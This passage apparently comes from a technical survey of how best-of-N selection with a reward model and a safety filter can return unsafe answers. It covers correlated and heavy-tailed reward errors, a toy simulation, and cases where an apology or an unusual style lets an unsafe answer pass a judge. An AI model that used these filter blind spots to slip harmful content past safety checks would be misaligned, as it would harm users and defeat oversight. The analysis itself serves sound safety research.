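Simulation researchers have studied a closely related problem for years under the name constrained ranking and selection. For example, a planner might want the epidemic policy that leads to the least disease among those that fit a budget, but can estimate each policy's disease and cost only by running a random simulation many times. The usual procedure is filter-then-rank, which removes the policies whose estimated cost exceeds the budget and ranks the rest by estimated disease.

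Hunter and Pasupathy (2013), in *Optimal Sampling Laws for Stochastically Constrained Simulation Optimization on Finite Sets*, identify four ways in which this procedure can miss the best feasible option, meaning the best of those that truly satisfy the constraint:

- The filter wrongly rejects the best feasible option.
- A feasible but worse option gets a better estimate. This is a false ranking.
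- The filter wrongly accepts an infeasible option that truly performs better. This is false feasibility.
- The filter wrongly accepts an infeasible option that performs worse, and this option also gets a better estimate, so both errors occur together.

For a dangerous prompt, a detailed and accurate set of instructions can be selected if the cost model wrongly rates it as feasible, while an answer that is both harmful and useless can be selected only if the reward model also overrates it.

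As the number of simulation runs grows, the probability of a wrong choice falls exponentially, at a rate set by the most likely of the four failures. For example, an option might be worse than the best one by a and violate the constraint by b, both measured in standard deviations of a single run. If the planner has simulated the best option so often that its estimate is almost exact, and the errors in the bad option's reward and cost estimates are normal and independent, the probability of choosing the bad option after n runs falls roughly as e^(−n(a² + b²)/2). The squares of the two gaps add because two unlikely errors must occur together.

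Hunter and Pasupathy assume that the two estimates are independent. Hunter (2011), in *Sampling Laws for Stochastically Constrained Simulation Optimization on Finite Sets*, also treats correlated normal estimates. In that work low values are desirable on both measures, so the dangerous correlation is positive. Writing q for it (q = −ρ in the notation for reward and cost errors), the exponent (a² + b²)/2 becomes

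(a² − 2qab + b²) / (2(1 − q²)).

For an option with a gap of 1 on each measure, the exponent is 1 with independent estimates and 0.56 with q = 0.8. Once q reaches the ratio of the smaller gap to the larger one, the exponent depends only on the larger gap. With a = 1, b = 2 and q = 0.8, the exponent is 2, the same as for an option that violated the constraint by the same amount but was no worse than the best on the other measure. This is because the luck that makes the option look feasible is then enough to make it look better as well.

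Hunter also finds that the correlation between each competitor's two estimates affects how fast wrong choices become rarer, but the correlation between the best option's two estimates does not.

A planner can use these exponents to divide the simulation runs among the options. *Closed-Form Sampling Laws for Stochastically Constrained Simulation Optimization on Large Finite Sets* (Pujowidianto, Hunter and colleagues, 2012) shows that, with very many options, the number of runs for each inferior option should be inversely proportional to its exponent. An option with a gap of 1 on each measure therefore needs 1.8 times as many runs at q = 0.8 as with independent estimates.

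Andradóttir, Goldsman and Kim (2005), in *Finding the Best in the Presence of a Stochastic Constraint*, found that correlation had almost no effect on a procedure that simulates each option until its feasibility is clear and then compares the options that remain. They point out that correlation is likely in practice, since a factory's throughput and downtime, for example, usually move in opposite directions. In 10,000 trials with 25 options, 13 of them feasible, the procedure chose correctly 97.6% of the time with a correlation of −0.9, 97.3% with 0 and 97.6% with +0.9. The average number of runs stayed between 3,985 and 4,081.

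Andradóttir and colleagues expected this, because their procedure uses a bound that adds up the probabilities of the separate errors and holds whatever the dependence between them. If each check is reliable on its own, correlation cannot raise the total error probability above that sum. Correlation also had little chance to matter in their test, because in both arrangements they describe, every infeasible option was truly better than the feasible ones on the main measure. An infeasible option that was wrongly judged feasible would probably have been selected for its true performance, and none needed a favorable error on both measures.

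The probability of a wrong choice also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Pujowidianto, Lee and Chen (2013), in *Minimizing Opportunity Cost in Selecting the Best Feasible Design*, instead measure the loss from a wrong choice, which they split into lost performance and a penalty for violating the constraint. They note that a decision maker may prefer a procedure that is right 10% of the time but loses $1 per mistake to one that is right 90% of the time but loses $1 million per mistake. In the limit of many runs, their allocation rule does not depend on the size of the losses, because the exponential fall in the error probabilities outweighs any fixed loss.

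That exponential fall is not guaranteed in best-of-N, because another draw from the reference model adds a new candidate with its own pair of errors and leaves the errors of the existing candidates unchanged. In simulation, another run gives new information about the same option and shrinks the errors in both estimates. The closest equivalent for best-of-N is a separate judgement of the same answer by a person or another model, which helps only to the extent that it does not repeat the errors of the reward and cost models.

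Best-of-N can fail in the same four ways, but without the guarantee that these failures become rare. In the normal model, the balance between them depends on variances and correlations. Wachi and colleagues analyse filter-then-rank without assuming normal scores. In their analysis, the outcome at large N depends on how often unsafe answers that pass the filter get extremely high reward scores.

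## Rare unsafe answers that pass the filter

The answers that pass a safety filter include truly safe ones (group A) and unsafe ones that the filter wrongly accepts (group B). Wachi and colleagues use this split to separate two causes of failure. Contamination is the presence of group B among the accepted answers, and it depends only on the reference model and the filter. Amplification occurs when ranking by reward picks from group B more often than B's share of the accepted answers. They call the result safety hacking if the returned answer belongs to group B, but not if the system abstains because no answer passes.

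Bad answers that pass a filter do damage even without a reward model. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that generate solutions to coding problems until one passes a set of unit tests. Some wrong solutions also pass, and resampling doesn't reduce their share of the passing solutions, so accuracy has a ceiling that no amount of computing can raise. Filter-then-rank selection also starts with a pool that contains some bad answers, and then picks the answer with the highest reward score.

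### When an unsafe answer is certain to win

Let Ψ_A(t) be the probability that a sample from the reference model belongs to group A and has a reward score above t, and let Ψ_B(t) be the same probability for group B. Each depends on how common the group is and how high its answers score.

An unsafe answer is certain to win if no safe accepted answer in the batch scores above t and at least one unsafe accepted answer does. The probability that none of the N draws is a safe answer above t is (1 − Ψ_A(t))^N. This includes batches where neither group has an answer above t, which have probability (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))^N. Subtracting them gives

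P(unsafe winner) ≥ (1 − Ψ_A(t))^N − (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))^N.

The bound holds for every t, so it is most informative at the t that maximizes it. Suppose that 1% of all draws are unsafe, pass the filter and score above every safe answer. If t is the highest safe score, Ψ_A(t) is zero and the bound becomes 1 − 0.99^N. The chance of returning an unsafe answer is then at least 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 500.

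A matching upper bound comes from the opposite event, in which at least one safe answer scores above t and no unsafe one does. Both bounds are easier to use when written in terms of the average counts per batch, N·Ψ_A(t) and N·Ψ_B(t). If a batch contains on average α < 1 safe answers and γ unsafe answers above t, the failure probability is at least (1 − α)(1 − e^(−γ)). If it instead contains on average γ safe answers and α unsafe answers above t, the failure probability is at most α + e^(−γ). For example, with an average of 5 safe answers and 0.01 unsafe answers above t, the failure probability is at most 1.7%.

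### Why small average errors are not enough

As N grows, the outcome depends on which group's scores extend higher. Wachi and colleagues prove that the failure probability tends to 1 if there is a threshold, which may rise with N, above which the average number of safe answers goes to zero and the average number of unsafe answers grows without limit. This condition can hold even if only one draw in a million falls in group B.

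If reward errors vary more among accepted unsafe answers (group B) than among accepted safe ones (group A), that is enough for selection to favor unsafe answers once the number of samples N is large. Suppose that the true rewards of accepted answers lie in a limited range, and that reward errors are normal with standard deviation σ_A in group A and a larger σ_B in group B. The largest of n errors with standard deviation σ is roughly σ√(2 log n). Group B has fewer draws because it is rarer, but if its share of the samples is fixed, this changes log n only by a constant. The largest error in B therefore exceeds the largest in A by roughly (σ_B − σ_A)√(2 log N). This gap grows slowly but has no upper limit, so it eventually outweighs any advantage in true reward that the safe answers have.

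An even simpler example shows how little the average errors reveal. The reference model has two possible answers, a safe one with probability 1 − ε and an unsafe one with probability ε. Both have a true reward of zero. The safety and reward models score the safe answer correctly, but the safety model gives the unsafe one exactly the minimum passing score, and the reward model gives it a small positive score ξ.

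Each model's root-mean-square error is proportional to √ε, so both errors go to zero as the unsafe answer becomes rarer. But filter-then-rank returns the unsafe answer whenever it appears in the batch, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N for N draws. With ε = 0.001, about 3,000 draws make failure 95% likely. In general, the number of draws needed is of order 1/ε.

This is also the worst possible failure rate for an unsafe answer of that frequency, since no procedure can return an answer it hasn't drawn. The example is artificial because the two answers are equally useless, so the slightest overestimate decides between them. If the safe answer were truly better, the unsafe one would be selected only if ξ exceeded that advantage. The average errors could still be tiny, because they weight each answer by how often the reference model gives it, not by how often selection returns it.

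### The toy problem

Wachi and colleagues simulated three classes of answer and a filter that accepts answers with safety scores of at least 0.8. Higher safety scores are better, unlike cost scores.

| Class | Share of draws | Safety score | True reward | Standard deviation of reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe, accepted | 39% | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B: unsafe, accepted | 1% | 0.90 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
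| C: rejected | 60% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

One in 40 accepted answers is unsafe. The simulation used 5,000 batches at each N and excluded those with no accepted answer. As N increased from 1 to 8,192, the share of unsafe winners rose from 0.023 to 0.9996, and the winner's average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200. Calculating the rates directly from the same settings shows where the change happens.

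| N | Winner unsafe | Winner's average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 0.79 |
| 100 | 14% | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 69% | 0.39 |
| 8,192 | 99.9% | 0.20 |

Ranking does no harm up to about N = 10, because safe answers are better in this example and few batches contain an unsafe accepted answer. The failure rate passes one half at about N = 550. At N = 8,192, answers scoring above 1.75 on reward include an average of 0.003 safe ones and 5 unsafe ones per batch, so the lower bound on the failure rate is about 0.99.

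By then the selected answer is neither safe nor helpful. Its reward score averages about 2.6, but its true reward is 0.2, the lowest of the three classes. This differs from the joint normal model of reward and cost, where filter-then-rank returned answers that were more harmful but also more helpful.

Two control runs confirm the cause. When the simulated procedure picked at random among accepted answers, the failure rate stayed near 2.5% at every N. When Wachi and colleagues reduced the noise on class B to 0.2, its level on class A, the failure rate of filter-then-rank fell to zero by N = 32.

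A correlation coefficient would not reveal the problem. The reward errors average zero in every class, and all the answers in a class have the same safety error, so the correlation between the two errors is exactly zero. The errors are still dependent, because the reward errors are five times as spread out where the filter is wrong. Ordinary ranking accuracy would also look acceptable, because the reward model scores a random safe accepted answer above a random unsafe one 72% of the time. A developer would have to compare the spread of reward errors between the two accepted classes to find the problem, but a labelled sample of 400 accepted answers would contain only about 10 from class B.

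The theorem depends on reward scores, whatever their source, so it also covers prompts where the unsafe answers really are more helpful. The winner can be unhelpful as well as unsafe only if its high reward score comes from error.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Errors can dominate the top scores when the noise is unequal, and also when it has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly with its size than under any exponential distribution. With normal errors, an error above five standard deviations is about 110 times rarer than one above four. Under a power law where the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x³, an error above five is only about twice as rare as one above four.

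Suppose half of all answers have a true reward of 1 and half have 0, and the reward model gives one answer a score of 10. Either the answer is good and the error is 9, or it is bad and the error is 10. The strength of the evidence that it is good depends on how many times more likely an error of 9 is than an error of 10.

| Error distribution | Likelihood ratio at a score of 10 | At a score of 100 | Share of good winners as N grows |
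|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | about 13,000 | astronomically large | 100% |
| Laplace (two-sided exponential), scale 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 73% |
| Power law as above | 1.5 | 1.04 | 50% |

Under the power law, an extreme score ends up carrying no information about the answer's quality, so selection eventually does no better than chance. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version for answers whose score exceeds a rising threshold. Their average true value returns to the average over all answers under these conditions:

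- The error is independent of the true value, which has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger requirement than having a heavy tail. When the sum of two such errors is very large, the cause is almost always a single huge error.
- The upper tail of the true value is lighter than that of the error by more than a factor of t at high values t. True values with an upper limit meet this condition automatically.

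If the error is instead independent and has a sufficiently light tail, such as a normal distribution's, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the selected answers grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that a proxy also remains an excellent guide when the true value follows a power law with a heavier tail than the error's.

True value can rise before falling back to the baseline. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding results for best-of-N itself when true rewards are bounded. With heavy-tailed errors, some finite N is best if any N beats a random choice. In simulations where answers were right half the time, errors followed a Student t distribution, which has power-law tails that are heavier with fewer degrees of freedom. The best N was 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three,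 and 22 to 24 with five. With 30 degrees of freedom, true reward was still improving at N = 512, although it must eventually fall back to the baseline.

A high overall correlation between proxy and true value offers little protection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* derives a rough limit on how selective one should be when the goal is bounded and the errors follow a power law. With a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Best-of-N picks from roughly the top 1/N, so it reaches this limit at about 7 answers. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

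Staying close to the reference model does not rule out the problem either. Kwa and colleagues show that if proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily small. It only has to give enormously overrated answers slightly more often. Nearly all its other answers are unchanged, so true quality need not improve. For best-of-N, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds how fast the proxy reward can grow. If the chance of a score above t falls like e^(−t^θ), the selected answer's average score grows at most in proportion to (log N)^(1/θ). Going from N = 10 to N = 1,000 then multiplies this limit by about 1.7 for normal-like tails (θ = 2) and by 9 for θ = ½. However, the bound applies only to the proxy score, which can still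 be mostly error even if it grows slowly.

Some evidence suggests that real reward models have light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat, and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. These tests measured scores rather than errors, and 16,000 samples provide little information about events rarer than one in 16,000. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed comes mainly from dependence between error and true value.

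### When the noise depends on the answer's true value

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is unbiased and light-tailed but depends on the true value. True values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. An answer outside that range scores 10 only if its true value is 10. An average answer scores 10 with an error of about 10, or five standard deviations, which is vastly more likely. Extreme scores therefore come from average answers, and the benefit of selection disappears.

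Gui and colleagues generalise this to best-of-N. When errors are normal and their spread depends on true reward, the winner's true reward tends towards the level with the noisiest scores, however low that is. The spread matters more than the true reward because the log-likelihood of a very high score s depends on the spread through a term in s², but on the reward only through a term in s. In simulations where low-reward answers had the noisiest scores, true reward rose and then fell within 512 draws in four of six settings. The largest fall was 1.94, on a scale from −1.73 to 1.73, and took best-of-N below random selection. In one of the settings where true reward fell, the reward model had a ranking accuracy of 0.828.

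For the toy problem, these results give the following limits for different kinds of reward noise. In every case, 2.5% of accepted answers are unsafe.

| Reward noise on classes A and B | Winner unsafe as N grows | Winner's average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal | 0% | 0.80 |
| Laplace, equal, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.04% | 0.80 |
| Power law, equal | 2.5% | 0.79 |
| Normal, larger on B | 100% | 0.20 |

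If the reward model's errors have the same heavy tail on safe and unsafe answers, ranking stops improving the selected answer but doesn't make it more likely to be unsafe. As the number of samples grows, the failure rate rises above 2.5% only if the errors have a longer tail on unsafe answers than on safe ones.

Equal spread does not guarantee this either. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* constructs a case where the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but its tail is heaviest for the worst options. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit. So a developer who found equal spreads in the two accepted classes could still miss a difference in their tails.

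Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the assumption of independence. If true value and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the average true value of options scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The expected true value rises with m whenever the variance of the true values, a, exceeds the variance of the errors, b. It can fall if the errors vary more and have a strong negative correlation with the true values. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and a correlation of −0.9, each one-point increase in m lowers the expected true value by about 0.57.

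In the less intuitive heavy-tailed example, true value has a minimum of zero, errors follow a power law, and low-value options tend to have larger errors. Stricter selection drives true value to zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. How quickly selection does harm therefore depends on both the weight of the tail and which options have the large errors.

### How far the assumptions hold

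The theory of Wachi and colleagues requires independent draws from a fixed reference model. Ordinary best-of-N meets this requirement, but tree search and systems that revise an answer after seeing its score do not, because they steer later candidates towards high proxy scores. They might therefore find the filter's mistakes with fewer attempts. Wachi and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

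Most of these results are proved for a single prompt, but they extend easily to many. If the limit theorem's condition holds for a share ρ of prompts, the overall failure rate is eventually at least ρ. A low average over prompts can therefore hide severe failures. If the condition holds for 5% of prompts and the others never fail, the overall rate levels off at 5%, although nearly every answer to the affected prompts is unsafe.

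The hardest assumption to assess is that N is large enough. In the toy problem, the noise on class B is five times that on class A. The limit theorem holds even when the noise on B is only slightly larger than on A, but it then takes vastly more draws for the effect to appear.

| Noise on class B (class A: 0.2) | Draws at which half the winners are unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | about 550 |
| 0.6 | about 4,000 |
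| 0.4 | about 1 million |
| 0.3 | about 50 trillion |

With noise of 0.3, the theorem still guarantees eventual failure, but only after more answers than anyone will ever draw. In the language-model experiments by Wachi and colleagues, which stop at N = 256, the increases were much smaller than in the toy problem, and with one of the two reward models there was a decrease.

The limit is also unrealistic for a language model if taken literally. With a maximum length, there are only finitely many possible answers, so reward scores have a highest value and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. If N grew without bound, the selected answer would be the accepted answer with the highest reward score, and the failure rate would go to 1 if that answer were unsafe and to 0 otherwise. At any practical N, the average numbers of safe and unsafe answers above a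 high score are more informative than the limit.

Those numbers are difficult to measure in advance. Gui and colleagues prove that when the winner is chosen from N answers, a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change its average true reward by at most Nδ times the full range of true rewards. A flaw in the top ten-thousandth of scores can shift the average by at most 1% of that range at N = 100, but can dominate the result at N = 100,000. They also prove that measuring performance up to any given number of draws cannot rule out a decline beyond it. Testing a filter and a reward model with 100 answers per prompt therefore gives little evidence about what they will select from 100,000.

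## Why the two models make the same mistakes

In their toy problem, Wachi and colleagues assumed that the reward model was noisiest on the unsafe answers that the filter wrongly accepted. Real reward and cost models can end up wrong about the same answers for several reasons, though not all of these produce the dangerous combination of overestimated reward and underestimated cost.

Suppose both models make the same error u in estimating some property of an answer. If the reward error is a·u plus unrelated noise and the cost error is b·u plus unrelated noise, their covariance is a·b·Var(u), which is positive only if a and b have the same sign. An answer that seems more careful than it is will tend to get a reward score that is too high and a cost score that is too low, which makes the correlation negative. A lock-picking guide whose steps don't work may look both more helpful and more harmful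 than it is, which makes the correlation positive, so the two errors partly cancel.

### A shared base model

If a developer builds both models from the same pretrained language model, both lack anything that model did not learn. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this for reward models. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences. At the largest size, the 25 resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons of helpfulness (mean 69.2%, standard deviation 0.6 points).

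The differences appeared when each reward model picked the best of 32 candidate answers. On average, a model scored its own winners 1.71 points above a random answer. Models from the same pretraining run gave those winners an average lead of 1.51 points, and models from other runs gave them 1.38. Models from the same run therefore shared about two fifths of the overestimate measured against the other runs. They also picked the same winner 47% of the time, compared with 35% for models from different runs. All 25 models learned from the same preference data, so the comparison cannot detect mistakes that came from that data.

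A reward model can also inherit values from its base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe two reward models that one developer built from different base models and trained on the same preferences. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model based on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one based on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, it took about 100,000 comparisons or more to overcome such a difference between Llama and Gemma. With a third base model, Qwen, a gap remained even then.

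A user might ask whether to stop taking a prescribed drug and get the answer that the choice is theirs and they should quit today. If the reward and cost models are both built on a base model that is biased towards personal autonomy, the reward model may score this answer too high and the cost model may score its danger too low, which would be an example of the negative correlation between their errors. This is an extrapolation, because neither study included a cost model.

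Different bases don't guarantee different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on 14,042 exam questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More recent tests point the same way:

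- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The figure for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

The models in these tests all answered the same question, but a reward model and a cost model score different qualities, so the findings are most relevant to errors of fact. If neither base model can identify a reassuring medical claim as false, the claim can raise the reward score and lower the cost score, even when the base models come from different companies.

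### Shared prompts and annotators

Two models trained on the same answers, with labels from the same people, can both learn those people's mistakes. For example, an answer might explain clearly how to replace a light fitting but never mention switching off the power. An annotator who misses the omission will rank the answer as helpful and mark it as safe. The reward model then learns to score such answers too high and the cost model learns to score them too low, so their errors are negatively correlated.

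Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this problem in their own evaluation. A large evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models detected less reward hacking after reinforcement learning than PaLM-2, which had not been trained on those preferences.

Annotators may also let their judgement of one quality affect their judgement of another. This is called the halo effect, and psychologists have documented it in human ratings since 1920. A good overall impression would raise the helpfulness rating and lower the harm rating, so the halo effect also produces the negative correlation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has language-model judges rate one criterion at a time to avoid this effect.

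*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the halo effect in 12 language models that graded 977 Portuguese essays on five skills. The average raw correlation between each judge's five grades ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. Much of this correlation reflects real ability, since good writers tend to be good at several things. The correlation that remained after adjusting for essay quality and each judge's severity averaged 0.26.

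Trained human raters may do no better than model judges. On two sets of English essays graded by both, the median model judge had a remaining correlation of 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other. The human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Sunkavalli regards the comparison as unresolved because an earlier analysis suggested the opposite and the results depend heavily on the calibration. Grading each skill in a separate call had a clearer effect, cutting the median from 0.31 to 0.16 among six cheaper judges.

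Labels written by a language model could spread the same mistakes even more widely. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the scores of 13 judges had an average correlation of 0.49 on two datasets with human labels and 0.71 on a third whose labels came from GPT-4. This is weak evidence, because the datasets differ in other ways and the judges may have been right more often on the third.

### Surface features

Reward models often respond to the form of an answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists length, formatting and confident language among the features that can raise a score regardless of quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and language-model judges preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. Across all the features tested, the models and judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

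The errors are dangerous only if the same feature also makes an answer look safer. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this by asking 11 language models to compare the safety of an answer with that of a copy altered in ways that did not change how safe it was. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the altered copy won minus the percentage the original won.

| Alteration | Median judge | Range across judges |
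|---|---|---|
| Apology at the start | +48 | −49 to +97 |
| Friendly offer of more help at the end | 0 | −17 to +10 |
| Longer wording, same meaning | −5 | −25 to +8 |
| Invented sources | −7 | −48 to +2 |

Length doesn't fit the simple explanation because it tends to raise reward scores, but most of these judges rated the longer copy slightly less safe, which would make the correlation positive. Invented sources lowered safety ratings similarly.

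The apology had by far the largest effect. In one example, the altered answer says that the chatbot cannot respond, then supplies the requested tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. If the reward model gives this answer a lower score because it resembles a refusal, both scores are too low and the correlation is positive. The reward penalty may be small, however. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that refusals did little to distinguish preferred from rejected answers in its data. The apology could then get an unsafe answer past the filter without lowering its ranking much.

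Confident tone and disclaimers are better candidates for the dangerous combination of errors, in which the reward score is too high and the cost score is too low. Suppose an answer confidently misidentifies a poisonous mushroom as edible and adds that foragers should always take care. The tone may raise the reward score, and the warning may lower the cost score. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did not test either feature, and they studied prompted judges, which may behave differently from trained cost models.

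Some of these biases come from annotators. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that people prefer longer answers and answers that match their beliefs. The average length difference in the data can still be tiny. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

### Unfamiliar answers

A reward model can be strongly biased on answers unlike its training data, even if that data shows little or no such preference. In the helpfulness data of Eisenstein and colleagues, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained a list. After reinforcement learning against the reward models, the share rose to about 50% for three of the five models and for their combined score. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way far from the training data.

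A cost model could share this weakness. Suppose both models learned from plain prose, and an answer gives dangerous instructions as a scene from a verse play. The cost model may miss the danger, while the reward model may score the unusual style far too high or far too low. If the reward model usually scores such answers too high, the correlation between the two models' errors is negative. If it scores them too low just as often, the correlation can be zero, but large reward errors will still be most common where the filter fails, as in the toy problem.

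Some errors in a learned cost model make an answer look less safe than it is. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, studied learned costs in control tasks such as simulated driving. Their evaluator marks a whole stretch of behaviour as unsafe if any moment in it is unsafe, so the model can learn to treat some safe moments as unsafe. They proved that a cost learned this way never understates the true average cost, provided the feedback covers every situation. They expect errors in unfamiliar situations, which the feedback doesn't cover.

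### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate answers to 1,024 test prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Across all their selection methods and values of λ, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.73. For the Beaver models, a dedicated reward model and cost model from the developers of Safe RLHF, the correlation was 0.13. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT tends to merge the two qualities, while the dedicated models score them largely independently.

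Both figures describe scores, and each score combines a true value with an error. A judge that made no errors would also produce a correlation of 0.73 if safer answers really were more helpful to that degree. How much we can infer about the errors depends on how noisy the ratings are. If half the variance in each rating is error, and the errors are unrelated to the true values, even a perfect correlation between the true values would contribute only 0.50. The errors would have to contribute the other 0.23, so they would need a correlation of at least 0.46 with each other. If only a tenth of the variance is error, the true values could account for the whole 0.73.

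The correlation of 0.13 is just as ambiguous, because the correlation between the true values can offset the correlation between the errors. If half the variance is again error, and true helpfulness and true harmlessness have a correlation of −0.6, as they might on dangerous prompts, then reward and cost errors must have a correlation of −0.86. Both figures also pool many prompts and methods, whereas best-of-N compares answers to one prompt.

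### Measuring the errors

To measure the errors, a developer needs trusted labels for both helpfulness and harm on a sample of answers. The residual, which is the difference between a model's score and the label, estimates the error. Kim and colleagues used residuals in a second test, where 20 language models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The residuals of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

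With a reward model and a cost model, three details affect the result:

- Scale. If both models report only half of every true difference, each error is minus half the true value, and the errors inherit the correlation of the truth. Fitting a line that predicts each score from its label, and using the departures from that line, avoids this.
- Prompts. Subtracting the average residual for each prompt removes errors that all its answers share, which don't affect their ranking.
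- Labels. If the new annotators make the same mistakes as those who labelled the training data, score and label are wrong together and the error vanishes from the residual. If one person supplies both labels, a halo effect can create a correlation that the models don't have. Separate annotators from outside the original pool reduce both problems.

A shuffling test can show whether the models' errors are more dependent than chance and shared difficulty would make them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ran one on nine language models from seven families. The models judged how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs relate, and each pair had labels from 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among pairs of similar difficulty. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, while independent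 errors would have produced fewer than one such case. For reward and cost models, the equivalent test would shuffle the cost residuals among answers to the same prompt.

An average correlation is a poor guide to the answers that selection returns, because selection depends on the top scores. Wachi and colleagues showed how much those scores matter by changing the reward model while keeping the candidates, filter and safety labels fixed. With 256 candidates per prompt, 13.4% of returned answers were unsafe when a Beaver model ranked the candidates, and 6.8% when Skywork did. The filter let through the same unsafe answers both times, but the two reward models ranked them differently.

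Calculating the correlation between reward and cost errors among winners alone would be misleading. An answer can win weighted selection because the reward model greatly overestimates its reward or because the cost model greatly underestimates its cost, so winners with more of one error tend to have less of the other. This makes the correlation look more positive, and therefore safer, than it is among all candidates.

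A better test compares accepted answers that have similar cost scores but different reward scores. The developer would label some of the highest-ranked answers and some ordinary ones. If the highest-ranked answers are more harmful, the reward residuals help explain why. Residuals near zero mean the answers really are more helpful, and large positive residuals mean the reward model overrated answers whose harm the cost model missed.

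### What separate labels leave unsolved

Safe RLHF has annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which probably reduces halo. The low correlation between the Beaver scores is consistent with that. But separate judgments may not remove all of it, since about half of the measured halo remained in Sunkavalli's experiment when the same language model graded each skill in a separate call.

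Separate questions don't give annotators knowledge they lack. Someone who doesn't know that the power must be off will get both labels wrong. Separate labels also don't change the training examples or the base model. Chittepu and colleagues, who followed the Safe RLHF method, trained their reward and cost models on the two sets of labels in a single dataset, BeaverTails. A style that is missing from such a dataset is unfamiliar to both models.

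When annotators label harm separately and ignore it in ranking helpfulness, true reward and true cost rise together on dangerous prompts. A high reward score can then indicate harm that the cost model missed, even if the two models' errors are independent.

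## What experiments show when only a reward model is used

Measuring a reward model's errors requires trusted judgements of many answers, and human judgements are expensive. Researchers have therefore mostly studied selection on a single score by using a larger reward model in place of human judges or by choosing tasks where a program can check the answer. Their results are the baseline for selection with both reward and cost models, because any damage the researchers found occurred without a cost model.

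### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues introduced the first design. Their stand-in for the true reward, called the gold model, was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from earlier work at OpenAI. It scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher score always counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. In the experiments, a proxy selects one of the sampled answers, and the gold model's score for that answer counts as its true reward.

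One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and with 30,000, it picked a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). Results for a single prompt are this erratic, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

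The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so it is flawed too. The experiment measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble people, in which case the experiment would understate the problem.

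### The scaling law

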